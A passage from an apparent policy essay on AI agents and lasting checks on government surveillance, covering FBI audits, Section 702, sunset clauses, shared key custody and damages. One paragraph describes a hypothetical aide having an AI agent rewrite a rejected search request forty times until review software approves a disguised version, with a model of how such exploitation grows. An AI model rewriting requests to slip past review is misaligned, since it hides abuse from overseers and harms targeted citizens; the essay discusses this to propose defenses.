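The FBI went in the opposite direction, giving staff easy access at first and adding restrictions only after thousands of violations. An agency that introduces AI agents in stages can start with tight limits and relax them as evidence accumulates. It should decide in advance which errors would lead it to tighten them again, because staff who depend on an agent will resist giving it up.

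### Political objections

The strongest objection to deliberate friction is that the people it restrains may be able to remove it. In 2020 the attorney general authorized an internal audit office at the FBI. The office helped improve compliance, but it was always understaffed, with more than a dozen positions vacant. Congress had not voted to weaken the audits, but in March 2025 the FBI told its employees that the office would become part of another division and lose its senior leader, who resigned the next month.

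Officials can also weaken a check while following its wording. The 2024 law bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches, and the FBI's deputy director must approve some of the most sensitive ones. In 2025 that job went to Dan Bongino, who had not been a career FBI employee. The FBI classified his appointment as a career position, so the ban did not apply to him. The inspector general found no violations of the ban.

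Another objection is that competition puts slow organizations at a disadvantage. A company that reviews its agents' work may lose customers to one that does not, and a military may fear that an enemy's systems will act first. IEX avoids part of this problem because its delay applies to every trader on the exchange. A law can likewise require the same delay or check of every company in a market. Laws bind rival armies less reliably, so the objection is much stronger in war. It is weaker for a motor vehicle department, which doesn't compete for drivers.

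A future government may also learn how to get around deliberate checks. Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that agencies need clear, repeatable review rules before they can defend decisions made with AI. A later government that inherits those rules can study which requests pass. Suppose review software rejects the aide's request for "nurses who signed the petition." The aide has an agent keep rewriting the request. The software accepts the fortieth version, "contacts for a workforce survey," and the official file records the search as properly approved.

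In Peterson's basic model, the chance that a government finds at least one abuse that passes review is

P = 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs

Here x is how widely the government uses the automated process, and s is how standardized the review is. η measures how easily officials can find and reuse tricks that work, and μ₀ covers opportunities that exist without standardized review. If μ₀ is zero, η is 0.1, and x and s are both 1, the chance is about 10%. If the government then uses the process five times as widely and makes review twice as standardized, the chance rises to 63%. Safeguards that halve η would lower it to 39%.

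Good records also deter open lawbreaking, so they reduce total risk at first. But in the model, further standardization can eventually do more to help a dishonest government than to expose it. Peterson acknowledges that this effect weakens or disappears if clearer rules leave fewer ambiguous cases to exploit. The argument is theoretical, and no data yet show how often governments learn to exploit review systems this way.

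Even so, the remedies are inexpensive. An agency can limit how often someone may resubmit a rejected request, show the earlier versions to the next reviewer, and assign different people to review a request and carry it out. A human reviewer who saw 39 rejected versions of the aide's request would have good reason to ask what the list was for. A law-following agent might refuse to write the fortieth, but the state would still need these checks in case the aide used a different agent.

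### What makes a check last

A statute is harder to remove than an internal policy. Many of the FBI's changes began as policies that a director could have reversed with a memo, until Congress wrote them into law in 2024. But the same law required the Justice Department to audit every search for an American only until April 20, 2026, at the latest.

Alston and Carugati argue in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* that governments keep new powers to observe people more easily than they keep new protections. Officials always have a reason to want more information. Even when a court or legislature later restricts these powers, the restriction usually applies only to future collection and leaves existing data in place.

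Lawmakers can counter this tendency by making the power expire unless they renew it, while making the checks permanent. Officials who want the power then have to keep bargaining for it. Congress used such a deadline in 2024, when it renewed Section 702 for two years and added the new limits on FBI searches. However, a useful power can lapse during an unrelated dispute, as the surveillance law did in June 2026.

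A check is harder to disable quietly when outside institutions share control of it. A state could encrypt the file that links petition signers to their addresses and divide the key among the election office, a court and an independent ombudsman, so that any two of them could open it together. The governor could not then get the addresses just by replacing the head of the election office. If one custodian were absent in an emergency, the other two could still open the file. But once the file is decrypted, someone can copy it, and a determined governor may pressure two custodians.

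An outside body can also hold the logs. If an agency's agents send a copy of every search record to an independent auditor as they work, the agency can't later delete the evidence. The auditor's copy would need access limits too.

Rights to sue let people enforce a check when officials will not, but they are of little use to people who never learn what happened to them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not prove that the government was about to intercept their messages. Prosecutors must tell defendants when they plan to use evidence from certain foreign intelligence surveillance, but in 2025 they gave this notice in only six criminal cases.

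Damages can restore some of the cost that agents remove. If the state owed $1,000 for each unlawful search, compiling a list of 12,000 nurses could cost it $12 million, even if an agent did the work cheaply. The Privacy Act already sets a minimum payment of $1,000 for intentional violations, but the Supreme Court has limited it to people who can prove a financial loss. Under that rule, a nurse would get nothing if her only harm was fear after learning that the governor's office had a list of critics' home addresses.
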